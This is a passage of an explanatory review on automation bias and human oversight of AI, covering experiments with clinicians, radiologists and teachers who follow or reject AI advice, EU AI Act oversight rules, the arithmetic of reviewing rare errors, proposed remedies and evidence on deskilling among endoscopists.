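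### Six explanations

Inattention explains how an expert accepts a wrong answer, but not why the expert stopped paying attention. Researchers have suggested at least six reasons, each of which leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Saved effort | People accept more errors when checking is slow, and few when the contrary evidence is in plain view |
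| Trust learned from a mostly correct tool | People accept more errors after a run of correct answers |
| Presumed authority | People defer more to the same answer when they think a machine produced it |
| Fluent wording | People accept the same wrong answer more often when it comes in assured prose |
| Shifted responsibility | People accept fewer errors when they feel answerable for the result |
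| Seeing the AI's answer first | People accept fewer errors if they commit to an answer of their own beforehand |

These explanations can all be true at once, and most experiments mix several of them. There is some evidence from medicine that people defer to save effort. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an AI's output gets harder to check, and that non-specialists and juniors agree with wrong output more often.

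Some evidence suggests that people accept wrong advice because they feel the machine is responsible for the task. The more strongly students in Skitka's study felt that the aid had taken over responsibility, the more of its wrong instructions they followed (a correlation of 0.66) and the more events they missed when it failed to announce them (0.44). But she asked them afterwards, when those who had followed the aid had a motive to say it was in charge. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable in an experiment, and it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful.

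People most often attribute overreliance on chatbots to their fluent wording, but this explanation has the least evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Researchers could easily design a test that gives doctors the same wrong diagnosis in either confident or hesitant prose and compares how many accept it.

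Learned trust differs from the other explanations because it is often sensible. Consider a doctor who is 80% sure that a patient has illness A and not illness B, when an AI that is right nine times in ten says B. If the two judgements are independent, the odds on A drop from 4 to 1 to

*4 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 0.44 to 1.*

Suppose a doctor is choosing between diagnoses A and B and thinks A is 80% likely, but the AI says B. If the AI is right nine times in ten, A is now only 31% likely, and she should change her mind. If the AI is right only seven times in ten on patients like this one, the odds on A become 4 × (0.3 ÷ 0.7), or about 1.7 to 1. A is then still 63% likely, and she should keep her diagnosis. She cannot tell from a single case how accurate the AI is on such patients, so she relies on its record, which may come from easier patients and overstate its accuracy on hers.

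Even when an expert is justified in switching to the AI's answer, she will be wrong 31% of the time. Accepting a wrong answer counts as overreliance, but it therefore doesn't prove automation bias. To prove that, a study would have to show that the expert checked the AI's answer less, or gave it more weight, than the AI's record justified.

### Radiologists who saw ten correct answers first

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that put radiologists in almost exactly this position. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first 10 correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

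| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists all saw ten correct suggestions first, which gave them reason to expect a reliable tool, but it was right only 70% of the time afterwards. The result fits the idea that they had learned to trust the tool, but does not prove it, because there was no comparison group that had not seen the ten correct suggestions.

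Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, but it more than doubled the chance of resisting a wrong one. Very experienced readers still misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The middle column shows that, in the same sitting, all three groups also rejected correct suggestions about a fifth of the time.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

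The radiologists had no particular preparation for working with AI. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomised trial in Pakistan of doctors who had been trained to use it. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ordinary reference sources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

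In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 20. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

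These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the whole difference comes from the flawed cases, and first-choice accuracy on those was about 62%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The others could hardly have been misled by it, so the effect on those who did consult it was probably even larger.

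The trial does not show how much of the measured drop came from bad advice misleading doctors. It had no group working without ChatGPT, so it could only compare doctors whose advice contained planted errors with doctors whose advice did not. Suppose unaided doctors would get a case right 75% of the time, and good advice raises this to 90%. A doctor who ignores bad advice is back at 75%, a drop of 15 points without any automation bias. Some of the measured drop must be lost help of this kind, and some must be doctors being misled by the wrong diagnosis, but the trial cannot separate the two. Every participant had taken the 20-hour training course, so the trial also cannot show whether the training helped, only that doctors can still be misled after it.

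### Teachers and the harsh mark

Experiments like these cannot separate the influence of a wrong answer from the influence of knowing that a machine gave it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment that changed only the label on the answer. The researchers sent 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. A list beside the work showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The suggestion was too harsh for some teachers, whose student had four correct answers and a fair mark of 8, and too lenient for the rest, whose student had one correct answer and a fair mark of 2. Each teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

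When the suggested mark was harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.39 marks from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had suggested it, and 1.59 if they thought an AI had. The difference is 0.20 marks (14%), or 0.30 (22%) in the researchers' regression. When the suggested mark was lenient, there was no detectable difference between teachers who thought it came from a colleague and those who thought it came from an AI. Monash University's *AI blind spot* says the AI label "substantially" reduced the chance of a correction, but the label widened the gap by at most a third of a mark out of ten. Teachers were also far from fully correcting harsh marks they thought came from a colleague.

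The design rules out several explanations for the difference between the labels. Teachers had little effort to save, because the list already gave the answer and checking took seconds. They saw no run of correct marks that could build trust and no fluent explanation that could persuade them, and they all saw the suggested mark before giving their own, whatever its label. The remaining explanation is something teachers assume about AI. Skitka's students stopped favouring the computer once the evidence was in plain view, but here the label still mattered for harsh marks.

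To explain why the effect appeared only for harsh marks, Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers to rate whoever had given the mark on ability, responsibility, fairness, intentions and how well they understood the marker's reasoning. The researchers attribute more than half of the effect to perceived ability and responsibility. Teachers who thought the AI competent and accountable let its strict marks stand, whereas doubts on all five counts usually led teachers to reject lenient ones.

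It is odd to explain teachers' deference to the AI by their high opinion of it, because on average they rated it lower than the colleague, for harsh marks as well as lenient ones. They also gave the ratings after marking, so some may have decided that the grader was competent because they had just agreed with it. A more useful finding may be that teachers thought differently of a colleague depending on whether the mark was harsh or lenient, but their view of the AI stayed the same. Goulas and colleagues infer that people see an algorithm as fixed and rule-following. If so, teachers may take a harsh mark from an AI as a strict standard they have overlooked and a lenient one as a malfunction, whereas they could put a colleague's harsh mark down to a bad mood. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it would account for the asymmetry without requiring teachers to admire the AI.

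Younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred most to the AI. Schools would probably choose the same teachers to try out an AI grader.

### Cognitive surrender

The label experiment involved no actual AI, but Shaw and Nave (2026) used a real chatbot in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles each have a tempting wrong answer. (In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.) Some participants worked without the chatbot. Others could consult it, and hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

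People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Unlike the Pakistani trial, this experiment had a group without AI, so the 15-point drop shows that wrong advice made people less accurate than they would have been without the chatbot. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

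Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's answer as their own without working one out. Somebody who uses a calculator, by contrast, hands over one step and remains in charge of the reasoning. Shaw and Nave add AI as "System 3" to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's division of thought into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2).

The behaviour is better established than the theory, because ordinary trust in a source that is usually right would produce much the same figures. Relying on the chatbot this way could even be good policy. People gain 25 points when it is right and lose 15 when it is wrong, so they do better overall as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time. Any leading model is far more accurate than that on such puzzles. The rise in confidence is harder to defend, since a person who feels surer after a wrong answer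 has less reason to check it.

Two of the experiments help show whether people follow a chatbot to save effort. In one, participants worked under time pressure. In the other, they earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they were right. Money and feedback reduced the problem, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy, which suggests that people were not only avoiding effort. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less or scored lower on reasoning tests were more likely to follow it. Shaw and Nave did not test experts working in their own fields, so the 15-point loss is weak evidence of how far specialists would follow a chatbot's mistakes. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the same business school as Shaw and Nave, nevertheless says the findings have significant implications for anyone who manages people.

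### Experts who reject good advice

Other research finds that people can rely on algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether to stake their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, such as predictions of how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. The model's mistakes were smaller than the human's, but people lost confidence in a model faster than in a human who had made the same mistake.

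Doctors can undervalue AI without having seen it fail. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, surveyed 372 Danish primary care doctors from about a fifth of the country's clinics. The doctors read about patients who might have a urinary tract infection, estimated the chance of infection and chose a treatment. They then saw a test result and answered again. Half believed the result came from an AI, and the others believed it came from a dipstick, the paper strip that clinics routinely use. The two tests were equally accurate, but the doctors changed their estimates 41% less when they believed the result came from an AI.

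This is the reverse of the harsh marks, because the AI label reduced the weight that experts gave to the information. About a third of the doctors largely ignored the AI. Health records showed that their clinics used less technology in general, but these doctors practised and prescribed much like the others, so they do not seem to have been worse doctors.

Doctors who did use the AI treated positive and negative results as equally informative, though one often reveals more than the other. In an invented example, half of a doctor's patients have an infection, and a test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and 40% of those who do not. A negative result lowers the chance of infection from 50% to 14%, but a positive one raises it only to 69%. A doctor who changes her estimate by the same amount in both directions, about 27 points, will put it at 77% after a positive result. If she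 prescribes antibiotics above 75%, she will prescribe them to patients who should not get them.

The Danish doctors also treated the AI's output as new evidence when it repeated information they already had from another test, which is the correlation neglect described earlier. Together, these errors led them to prescribe more antibiotics with the AI than without it, so doctors can distrust an AI and still prescribe more because of it.

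Radiologists show a similar mixture. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of what they had seen in the image themselves. As a result, they could be too slow to change their minds when the AI disagreed and too sure of themselves when it agreed.

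### Which mistake is more common

These findings contradict each other less than they seem to, because overreliance can happen only when the AI is wrong and under-reliance only when it is right. The same habit can therefore lead to both. For example, a doctor who gives way in 70 of 100 disagreements with an AI, and cannot tell when it is right, would on average accept 70% of its wrong advice in those cases and reject 30% of its correct advice.

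| Cases in which the AI is right, out of 100 disagreements | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 70 | 21 | 21 |
| 90 | 7 | 27 |

Without that ability, overreliance is more common when people accept the AI's advice more often than it is right, and under-reliance is more common when they accept it less often. The doctor behaves the same way in every row, but looks gullible with a less accurate AI and stubborn with a more accurate one.

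Researchers who plant errors in half the cases, or in 12 out of 40, are studying conditions close to the top row, and will find plenty of overreliance. A hospital with an excellent system is closer to the bottom row, where the more common mistake will be rejecting good advice, as in the fact-checking experiment, where people under-used the AI because they were too sure of themselves. The planted-error experiments are useful for measuring how people respond to a wrong answer, but they do not measure how many wrong answers people accept in a working week.

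Whether experts have already formed a view also seems to matter a good deal. The radiologists in the knee study committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and mostly kept it even when it was wrong and the AI was right. The Greek teachers saw a mark before giving their own, and many moved only part of the way from it. But these experiments differ in many other ways. Everett and colleagues varied the order and found clinicians slightly more accurate when they saw the AI's opinion first. That average combines good and bad advice, so it cannot show whether seeing the AI's opinion first makes its mistakes harder to resist.

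Whether people see a tool's mistakes probably matters too. Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after seeing it make mistakes. In a job like the loan officer's, where mistakes surface late or never, people can go on trusting a tool as much as they did after its first week. Better feedback could therefore help people use the tool better or turn them against it, depending on whether they see its successes as clearly as its failures.

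A count also doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. In the bottom row, accepting the 7 wrong answers could easily do more damage than rejecting the 27 right ones.

The table does not include omission errors, because a doctor has nothing to disagree with when the AI leaves something out. The trials with radiologists, doctors and teachers tested only wrong suggestions, not what people miss when the AI fails to flag something. Yet omissions made up most of the AI systems' severe errors in Wu and colleagues' medical cases. The best evidence on how people respond to omissions is still Skitka's simulator experiment, whose participants were students, not experts.

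## Does human review catch AI errors, and what improves it?

Organisations that use AI for serious decisions usually keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or correct what the AI does, or be able to stop it. This person catches only some of the AI's mistakes, because experts often follow wrong advice. Rare mistakes are also harder to spot, so reviewers may get worse at catching them as the AI improves. Several remedies have helped reviewers in experiments, but very few of those experiments took place in real work.

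### Why laws and companies require a person

Nobody can test an AI system for every situation it will meet. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents are meant to work without step-by-step instructions, so developers cannot list everything an agent might do. Thorough testing also costs more than most companies can afford. Most companies rely on having a person watch the system at work as a safeguard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use across 26 fields, in which 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their output.

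The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it.

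Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. Two competent people must then confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

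These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as hiring, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another delay if the standards are late again. Systems already on the market when the duties take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

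*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce. It also argues that placing this duty on providers neglects the causes of the bias that lie in a system's design and context. For example, a software company can warn radiologists about the bias, but the hospital decides how many scans they must read in a morning.

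### Green's objection and the moral crumple zone

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because the promise of a human check creates a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the frontline worker who was supposed to catch it.

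The evidence for the first flaw is strong. The second is plausible but harder to prove, because a survey of policies cannot show that agencies would have rejected these algorithms without the promise of oversight. Green's alternative is sensible either way. He wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then win approval in a democratic public review. A private company could adopt the first half of this by testing its reviewers before relying on them.

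In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that frontline worker's position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, who takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the water level directly, and the gauge the operators used instead was misleading, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but says that managers had ignored recurring trouble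 with the filters that started the accident, and that designers had left the operators to guess. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse whose job is now to check a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, people blame the nurse for missing it.

Experiments on blame give this mixed support. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI shared responsibility for an error, people assigned more of it to the person, even when they imagined being that person. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites conflicting results on driving. In one study, people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had made mistakes, and in another they blamed automated drivers more. Respondents in a further study expected developers to pay more compensation than users. Whether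 a reviewer becomes a crumple zone probably depends more on contracts, employers and courts than on what the public thinks is fair.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, say decisions on insurance claims, and 2% of them are wrong. A reviewer spends three minutes on each and catches half of the 20 errors. The review takes 50 hours and leaves 10 errors, so each error caught costs five hours of checking. In general,

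*checking time per caught error = time per output ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught).*

Here are some other cases, with invented error rates and catch rates and the same three minutes per output.

| AI's error rate | Share the reviewer catches | Errors caught per 1,000 | Errors left per 1,000 | Checking time per caught error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 70 | 30 | 43 minutes |
| 2% | 50% | 10 | 10 | 5 hours |
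| 1.5% | 30% | 4.5 | 10.5 | 11 hours |
| 0.5% | 30% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 33 hours |

The catch rate falls as you go down the table because people are worse at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that checking very accurate AI output can therefore cost more than checking mediocre output.

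In the third row, the AI is better than in the second, but more errors get through because the reviewer is less vigilant. This can happen only when the improvement is small. In the second row, 10 errors per thousand get past the reviewer, so any AI with an error rate below 1% would leave fewer even without review. Lower vigilance is therefore a weak argument against using a much better AI, but it is a good reason not to expect the reviewer to contribute as much as before.

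A reviewer can also spoil correct outputs. In the second row, 980 outputs were correct before review. If the reviewer wrongly changes just 1% of them, that adds about 10 errors and cancels the whole benefit of the review.

Even a harmless review may not be worth its cost. At $60 an hour, catching one error costs $300 in the second row and $2,000 in the last. A hospital would pay that to prevent a wrong cancer diagnosis, but few companies would pay it to prevent a clumsy letter. Higher volume can also outweigh a lower error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a hypothetical agency where AI-assisted development triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

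The easiest improvement is to check fewer outputs. Suppose the AI can flag 200 of the 1,000 outputs as doubtful, and these contain 15 of the 20 errors. A reviewer who checks only those 200 might catch 70% of their errors, because errors are more common in that group. The reviewer would then find 10.5 errors in ten hours, which is slightly more than before in a fifth of the time. The drawback is that nobody sees the five errors outside the flagged group.

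Buyers cannot tell from accuracy alone how much human review an AI system will need, because that also depends on how well the system identifies its likely errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Checking an agent's work

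Reviewing a claim decision means judging a single answer, but an agent may take dozens of steps before it delivers a result, and an early mistake may not be visible in that result. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes got the work right, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

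Giving reviewers a clearer view of what an agent did does not necessarily make them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. With the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries in between, people missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An employer who relied on users' opinions could therefore have overestimated how much the interface improved accuracy. METR's developers were similarly pleased with tools that slowed them down.

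### Explanations and warnings

Many proposals for better oversight have the AI explain its recommendations, on the theory that people who see its reasons can tell good ones from bad. The 2024 review of 106 experiments found no detectable benefit from explanations on average, and a newer experiment suggests why. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 online participants classify prices with an AI's help, and showed some of them which features had led to each recommendation. The explanations directly reduced how often people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also made the AI seem more competent and more responsible for the decision, and both perceptions were associated with giving up more correct answers. The explanations did not have comparable effects on how often people accepted the AI's good advice.

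The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but they measured trust and responsibility without manipulating them. The evidence for the role of trust and responsibility is therefore weaker than the evidence for the effect of the explanations. People who were already inclined to follow the AI may also have been inclined to trust it.

The format of an AI's explanation also affects how well reviewers catch its errors. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a news report on a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, says that radiologists did best when a language model explained its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors often use. This may be because radiologists can check the steps against the image, while a list mostly gives them more plausible diagnoses to consider.

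A simpler measure is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to classify invented tissue samples with help from an AI that always erred in the same direction. Those told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer wrong suggestions than those told that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. In another experiment, a general warning about errors and bias made people less likely to carry the AI's bias into later decisions they made alone.

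Their third experiment shows the limits of warnings. On a task that people do well unaided, those who worked without AI made fewer errors than those who had both the AI and the warning.

### A traffic light for doctors

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a signal that, unlike a general warning, shows doctors which AI answers to distrust. They gave 72 doctors six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of them. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

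Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the second group's reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, so the true average gain could be small. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. The doctors saw the test score and the traffic light together, so the trial cannot show which of them helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because only it varied from case to case. Vicente and Matute's result suggests that the test score might have helped more if it had been presented as an error rate.

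The intervention, which the researchers call a nudge, is also a second opinion from three other AIs, and it helps only if they don't make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. Qazi and colleagues put the errors in deliberately, so the other models had no particular reason to repeat them. Language models are often trained on similar data, so when ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the others may be more likely to make it too and show a green light. The benefit in a clinic would then be smaller than 7.6 points, and a green light on a wrong answer could do more harm than no light.

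### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think for themselves before they can rely on the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These arrangements reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked them less, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

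Reviewers can also rely on AI too little. The radiologists in the knee study committed to a diagnosis first and then mostly kept it, even when they were wrong and the AI was right. Clinicians in Everett and colleagues' study did slightly better when they saw the AI's opinion first. Answering first therefore suits work in which the AI is often wrong or its errors are especially dangerous. With a very accurate AI, it may mainly help people hold on to their own mistakes. Either way, it leaves the record an employer needs to count how often people were right or wrong to override the AI.

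### Feedback and planted errors

Reviewers could also learn from being told which outputs were wrong. The reanalysis of earlier experiments found somewhat better results where people received this feedback, but the difference was not statistically clear. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers received feedback throughout and only matched the AI.

When reviewers learn the right answer late or never, their employer has to create the feedback. In airports, software adds the image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns at once whether they spotted it. The test also makes threats less rare, which matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2007 study, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and others tried several ways of reducing this effect, and most failed. A short burst of practice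 with frequent targets and full feedback did help people search better when targets became rare again.

The same study found that people who miss rare targets are still able to detect them but have become more reluctant to say that a target is there. Planted errors therefore probably work by making reviewers more suspicious, which will also make them reject more good outputs. In baggage screening, a false alarm leads to a minute's search, but in medical advice it could mean rejecting a correct diagnosis.

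Planted errors also let an employer estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose a manager hides 20 known errors among the 1,000 claim decisions, which adds an hour of checking. The reviewer finds 12 of them, along with 12 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the reviewer catches about 60% of them, so there were about 20 real errors and about 8 remain. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so the manager would need to collect results over several months to narrow that range. The planted errors must also resemble the AI's own, which is difficult because an employer knows only about the kinds of error that somebody has already caught.

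### Training, time and authority

Training is the easiest remedy for organisations to buy, but the evidence that it works is poor. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed AI advice misled doctors who had taken a course on AI. The doctors in the traffic-light trial also had at least ten hours of training, yet the signal still raised their scores, so training had evidently left them room to improve. Neither trial included untrained doctors, so neither measured the effect of training. The European Union has meanwhile weakened its training rule. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

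Remedies will do little for reviewers who have no time to use them. Fifty hours for 1,000 outputs is more than a working week, and a company that gives one person an eight-hour day for the same outputs allows 29 seconds for each. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green saying that the people who check automated bans on email accounts are "on a tight schedule". More time alone would not be enough, because reviewers can spend it on checks that could never reveal the error, as the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did.

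Reviewers' authority is harder to measure than the time they have. A claims reviewer may have the formal power to overrule the AI, but if approving takes one click and overruling takes a written justification that a manager will read, most doubtful cases will be approved. Article 26 will require deployers to give overseers the authority they need, but it sets no test for whether they have it. An organisation could start by checking how often its reviewers overrule the AI, what happens to those decisions, and whether those who frequently overrule it fall behind on their targets. A simple experiment would give randomly chosen reviewers half as many cases or a one-click way to disagree, but none of the trials above did this.

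### Written cases and live work

| Remedy | In experiments | In live work |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Mixed results on prices and radiology cases | Not tested in these studies |
| Warnings about error | Fewer wrong suggestions followed, on invented tissue samples | Not tested in these studies |
| Case-by-case traffic light | Scores 7.6 points higher on six written cases | Not tested in these studies |
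| Review of doubtful cases only | More accurate and faster in fact-checking | Part of the Swedish breast-screening trial |
| Answering first | Less overreliance, but possibly more under-reliance | Part of the Swedish trial, but not tested separately |
| Outcome feedback | Slightly better results, not statistically clear | Not tested in these studies |
| AI training | No comparison with untrained people | Not tested in these studies |
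| Planted errors | Fewer rare targets missed after practice | Routine in airports, for baggage and not for AI output |
| More time and authority | Not tested in these studies | Not tested in these studies |

The Swedish trial is the best live evidence, but it cannot separate the effect of sorting by risk score from that of a first reading without the AI's marks, because every examination in the AI group went through both.

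This imbalance is typical of the field. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight as mostly controlled studies of artificial tasks or purely conceptual work, and therefore disconnected from what overseers actually do. The most serious difference between written cases and clinical practice is how common the errors are. Half the cases in the traffic-light trial contained an error, and Wolfe's volunteers missed only 7% of their targets when targets were that common. Doctors who meet one error in a hundred cases may therefore be much less attentive than the trial suggests. However, a doctor in a clinic can question the patient, which may expose a mistake that a written case would hide.

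Live trials are rare partly because AI errors are rare. To show reliably that a remedy raises the share of errors caught from 50% to 70%, researchers need about 90 errors in each of two groups. In written test cases, they can plant as many errors as they need. With real outputs and a 2% error rate, they need 9,000 outputs, which take 450 hours to review at three minutes each, and an independent check of all 9,000 to establish which were wrong. At a 0.5% error rate, they need 36,000 outputs and 1,800 hours. Hiding known errors among real outputs would let a trial use far fewer outputs and hours of review, and would test reviewers in their normal work, with their usual workload and reasons for hurrying.

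## Do experts lose skill when they rely on AI?

People can review an AI's work only if they know enough to judge it, and most gained that knowledge by doing the work themselves. Relying on AI could cause three problems. Trained people may lose the ability to judge the work because AI now does the tasks that kept them in practice, which researchers call deskilling. Learners may never gain that ability. Both groups may fail to notice the gap because the work they hand in still looks good. The evidence is strongest for learners, disputed for trained experts and mostly indirect for people failing to notice the gap.

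### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. A doctor's skill is usually measured by the share of their colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

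The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, while doctors got used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
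|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

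The last row of the table is the most puzzling. Doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, although 20 randomised trials found that such systems raise detection by 8.1 percentage points on average. A change in patients or workload would explain this, as would deskilling if the AI made up for only half of what the doctors had lost. Budzyń and colleagues point out that deskilling would also cast doubt on the earlier trials, because the comparison would have exaggerated the AI's benefit if doctors in those trials had become worse at working without it.

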